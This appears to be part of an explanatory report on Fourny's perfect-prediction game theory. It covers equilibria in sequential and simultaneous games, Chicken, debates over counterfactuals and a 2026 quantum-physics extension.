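You can find the same path more quickly. At each choice, the player takes the option that contains her best remaining outcome. You then discard any outcome on that branch that gives her less than the best score she could have had from any other option. Peter's best score is 1, which requires handing over the loaf, and the best he could get otherwise is 0, so you discard the outcome that gives him −1.

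### What the theorems guarantee

Fourny and colleagues proved that a game has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium if it is finite and has no chance moves, every player can see all earlier moves, and no player is indifferent between any two outcomes. The last condition rules out ties, which could leave the procedure with nothing to discard.

They also proved that the equilibrium is always *Pareto-optimal*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Backward induction can lead to outcomes that aren't Pareto-optimal, as in the example of the unsold loaf. But they note that the equilibrium isn't always better for every player than the outcome of backward induction.

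The difference grows in longer games. In the take-or-leave game, a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time, and two players take turns choosing whether to take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it. Under backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. Under perfect prediction, both players leave the pot until the end. In the version that Fourny and colleagues work through, the first player scores 5 this way instead of 1.

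The take-or-leave game also raises a difficulty for backward induction that game theorists have debated for decades. The first player takes the dollar because of what rational players would do later. But if he left it, he would be doing something a rational player supposedly never does, and it is unclear why the second player should still assume that everyone is rational. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium avoids this difficulty because it requires no assumptions about how people play in parts of the game they never reach.

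### When the players move at the same time

*Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extended the idea to games in which players don't see each other's moves, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of a player's moves has a worst score it could give her, and the highest of these is her guarantee. The procedure excludes every outcome that gives any player less than her guarantee, recalculates the guarantees from the outcomes that remain, and repeats until it can exclude no more. If a single outcome is left, it is the *Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*.

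With the scores used in this report, the Prisoner's Dilemma takes two rounds.

| Round | Worst score if you cooperate | Worst score if you defect | Outcomes excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | One player cooperates and the other defects |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Both defect |

Mutual cooperation is the only outcome that both players would still choose after foreseeing it. The elimination argument reaches the same answer, but it needs Omega to say that the moves will match, whereas here the players work that out themselves. Nobody would cooperate knowing that the other was going to defect, because defecting guarantees at least 1. So if you had cooperated, X would have cooperated too, and you would have scored 3. You would therefore rather cooperate if you foresaw mutual defection. You would not want to defect if you foresaw mutual cooperation, because X would have foreseen your defection and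 defected as well.

This reasoning doesn't require X to be your twin or to face the same choices as you. Fourny gives an example in which the players' positions are quite different. The row player's score comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Middle | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| Bottom | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

In the standard analysis, the row player chooses Bottom because it is his best move whatever the column player does. Her best reply is Right, so he scores 5 and she scores 6.

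Under perfect prediction, the row player can initially guarantee himself 5 by choosing Bottom, and the column player can guarantee herself 3 by choosing Right. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: (6, 8), (8, 5) and (5, 6). Among these, Top guarantees him 6 and Left guarantees her 8. Only (6, 8) meets both guarantees, so he chooses Top and she chooses Left. Both do better than in the standard analysis, although he could apparently have got 7 by switching to Bottom.

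Fourny proved that if there are no ties and the players don't randomise, a game has at most one Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium, and that any such equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. In a computer test of 12 million three-by-three games, about 9 million had one and the rest had none.

### Chicken and an opponent known to foresee your move

Chicken is one of the games without an equilibrium. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve.

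| | X goes straight | X swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| You swerve | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Swerving guarantees you 1, so the first round excludes only the crash. With the crash excluded, going straight guarantees you 3, and the same is true for X. No outcome gives both of you 3, so the second round excludes every remaining outcome. For example, if you both foresaw that you would swerve and X would go straight, you would want to go straight too, because you would be certain that X would then have swerved.

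Steven Brams's *Superior Beings* (1983) considers games in which only one player is omniscient and the other knows it. In Chicken, such foresight can be a handicap. Suppose the omniscient player, X, foresees your move and chooses the best response to it. If you go straight, X swerves to score 1 rather than 0, and you score 3. If you swerve, X goes straight and you score 1. You therefore go straight, and X scores less than you do.

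X is at a disadvantage because it foresees your move and is known to adapt to it. It would do better if you thought it couldn't foresee your move, or if it could convince you that it would go straight whatever it foresaw. An ordinary driver would be in the same position as X if you knew that Omega would tell her your move before she chose.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent X who foresees your move and picks its best reply does not bring about cooperation. X defects whichever move it foresees, getting 5 if you cooperate and 1 if you defect, so you defect too. Cooperation in Fourny's version therefore also requires that you foresee X's move, and that you would have foreseen a different move if X had made one.

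In Chicken, a driver facing Brams's omniscient player has the advantage, because she can drive straight knowing that the other will foresee it and swerve. If both drivers are perfect predictors, both have this advantage. Each can count on the other to swerve, which rules out every outcome.

### Whether the past would have been different

A standard game theorist will object that, in the baker's sale, Mary already has the loaf when she chooses. Nothing she does can change that, so she should treat Peter's move as given and compare a payoff of 2 with a payoff of 1.

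Fourny (2017), in *On the Importance of Correlations in Rational Choice*, replies that an event can depend on you through correlation as well as causation, and that correlation has no direction in time. If Mary's choice is correlated with Peter's earlier move, then his move is correlated with her choice. Fourny therefore regards the independence of past moves from later choices as an axiom that a theory may adopt or replace, as geometers replaced one of Euclid's axioms.

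The reply shows that the theory is coherent, but correlation alone doesn't show what one person would have done if the other had acted differently, as with the two traders who buy the same shares. Mary's reasoning requires that Peter *would have* kept the loaf if she had walked off. Fourny is clearer about this in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, which distinguishes such claims from correlations and notes that this sort of dependence can hold in one direction without holding in the other. The paper uses this distinction to separate the theory from EDT. Both the theory and CDT concern what would have happened, but they give different answers.

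Fourny and colleagues don't claim to have proved that answer. They support it by pointing out that many people take one box in Newcomb's problem, and that many pay for bread when they could get away without paying. Backward induction predicts the opposite in both cases. But customers may also pay because they want to be honest or because they will need bread again tomorrow, and neither reason requires any view about what Peter would have done.

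The paper adds that the sale can go ahead even if the players aren't perfect predictors, as long as they believe they are. Someone who chooses policies needs to believe much less. Suppose the scores are amounts of money, Peter foresees Mary's response correctly with probability *a*, and he hands over the loaf only if he expects her to pay. A customer who would pay then gets *a* on average, and one who would walk off gets 2(1 − *a*), so being willing to pay is better when *a* is above two thirds.

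The assumption also creates a logical problem. In the three-by-three game, the procedure eventually excludes every outcome in which the row player chooses Bottom. To explain why he doesn't choose it, we have to say what would have happened if he had, but the theory has already excluded every possible answer. FDT has the same problem when an agent supposes that her own procedure returns something it doesn't.

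Fourny (2018), in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*, deals with this by assuming that players would be worse at logic in situations that don't actually occur. The actual players can carry out every round of the elimination. If someone had moved differently, the players could carry out fewer rounds, and with each further change, fewer still. Eventually they would regard any outcome as possible, and the reasoning can start from that point. Fourny conjectures that players can't know each other's strategies and be rational in every possible situation while also being perfect at logic in all of them.

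The most recent extension applies the assumption to physics. According to Bell's theorem, no theory in which particles carry hidden local properties can reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics if experimenters' choices of what to measure are independent of everything those choices couldn't have caused. Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny (2026), in *Extending quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory*, drop that condition and treat an experiment as a game between the observers and the universe. They used a neural network to learn player scores that would make the game's equilibrium reproduce the frequencies quantum theory predicts. The match was close in a simulated experiment with two observers, each with two possible measurements and two possible results.

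Pauschitz and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They fitted the scores to the quantum predictions, so the match shows that a deterministic model of this type can reproduce the statistics in one simple case. It doesn't show that nature works this way, and it gives a customer holding a loaf no new reason to think that the baker's move depended on hers.

### Hearing the outcome announced

Suppose Omega announces a game's outcome to both players before they move. Which announcements can be true depends on what the players believe about moves they don't make.

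| Game | If each player treats the other's move as fixed | If the players assume perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and customer | "There will be no sale" | "Peter will hand over the loaf and Mary will pay" |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | "You will both defect" | "You will both cooperate" |
| Chicken | "You will go straight and X will swerve", or the reverse | None |

In the right-hand column, Omega never has more than one true announcement to choose from, so we don't need to specify how it chooses. This avoids a difficulty that arose with agents who conform to whatever they hear. A conformist cooperates because Omega said she would, but these players would reach the same outcome if Omega said nothing.

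Suppose Mary has heard that she will pay and is now holding the loaf. She is free to walk off in the sense that nothing prevents her. Fourny makes the same point about moves that the procedure excludes, arguing that if a player made one, this would show only that the theory's assumptions were false, not that she had lacked free will. Mary does not want to walk off, because she believes that Peter would have kept the loaf if she were going to. That belief is her reason for paying, and the announcement adds nothing to it. If she came to think that the loaf was hers whatever she did, she would want to leave without paying, and Omega could not have truthfully said that she would pay.

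It is harder to say that Mary has no wish to deviate when the equilibrium leaves her worse off than backward induction would. Suppose she would rather have no loaf than pay for one.

| Peter | Mary | Peter's score | Mary's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the loaf | (no choice) | 0 | 1 |
| Hands it over | Walks off | −1 | 2 |
| Hands it over | Pays | 1 | 0 |

The procedure runs as before, discarding the outcome in which she walks off because Peter would have foreseen it and kept the loaf. He therefore hands it over, she pays, and she scores 0. By the theory's own assumption, she would have scored 1 if she had been going to walk off, since Peter would have kept the loaf. Under FDT and UDT, this is a reason to be a customer who walks off. The Perfect Prediction Equilibrium doesn't count it as one, because walking off is inconsistent with her having the loaf, and the procedure discards inconsistent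 outcomes whether or not she would have preferred what would have happened instead. Peter can therefore sell her bread that she doesn't want, much as Omega could collect $5 from anyone who would pay on hearing that they were going to.
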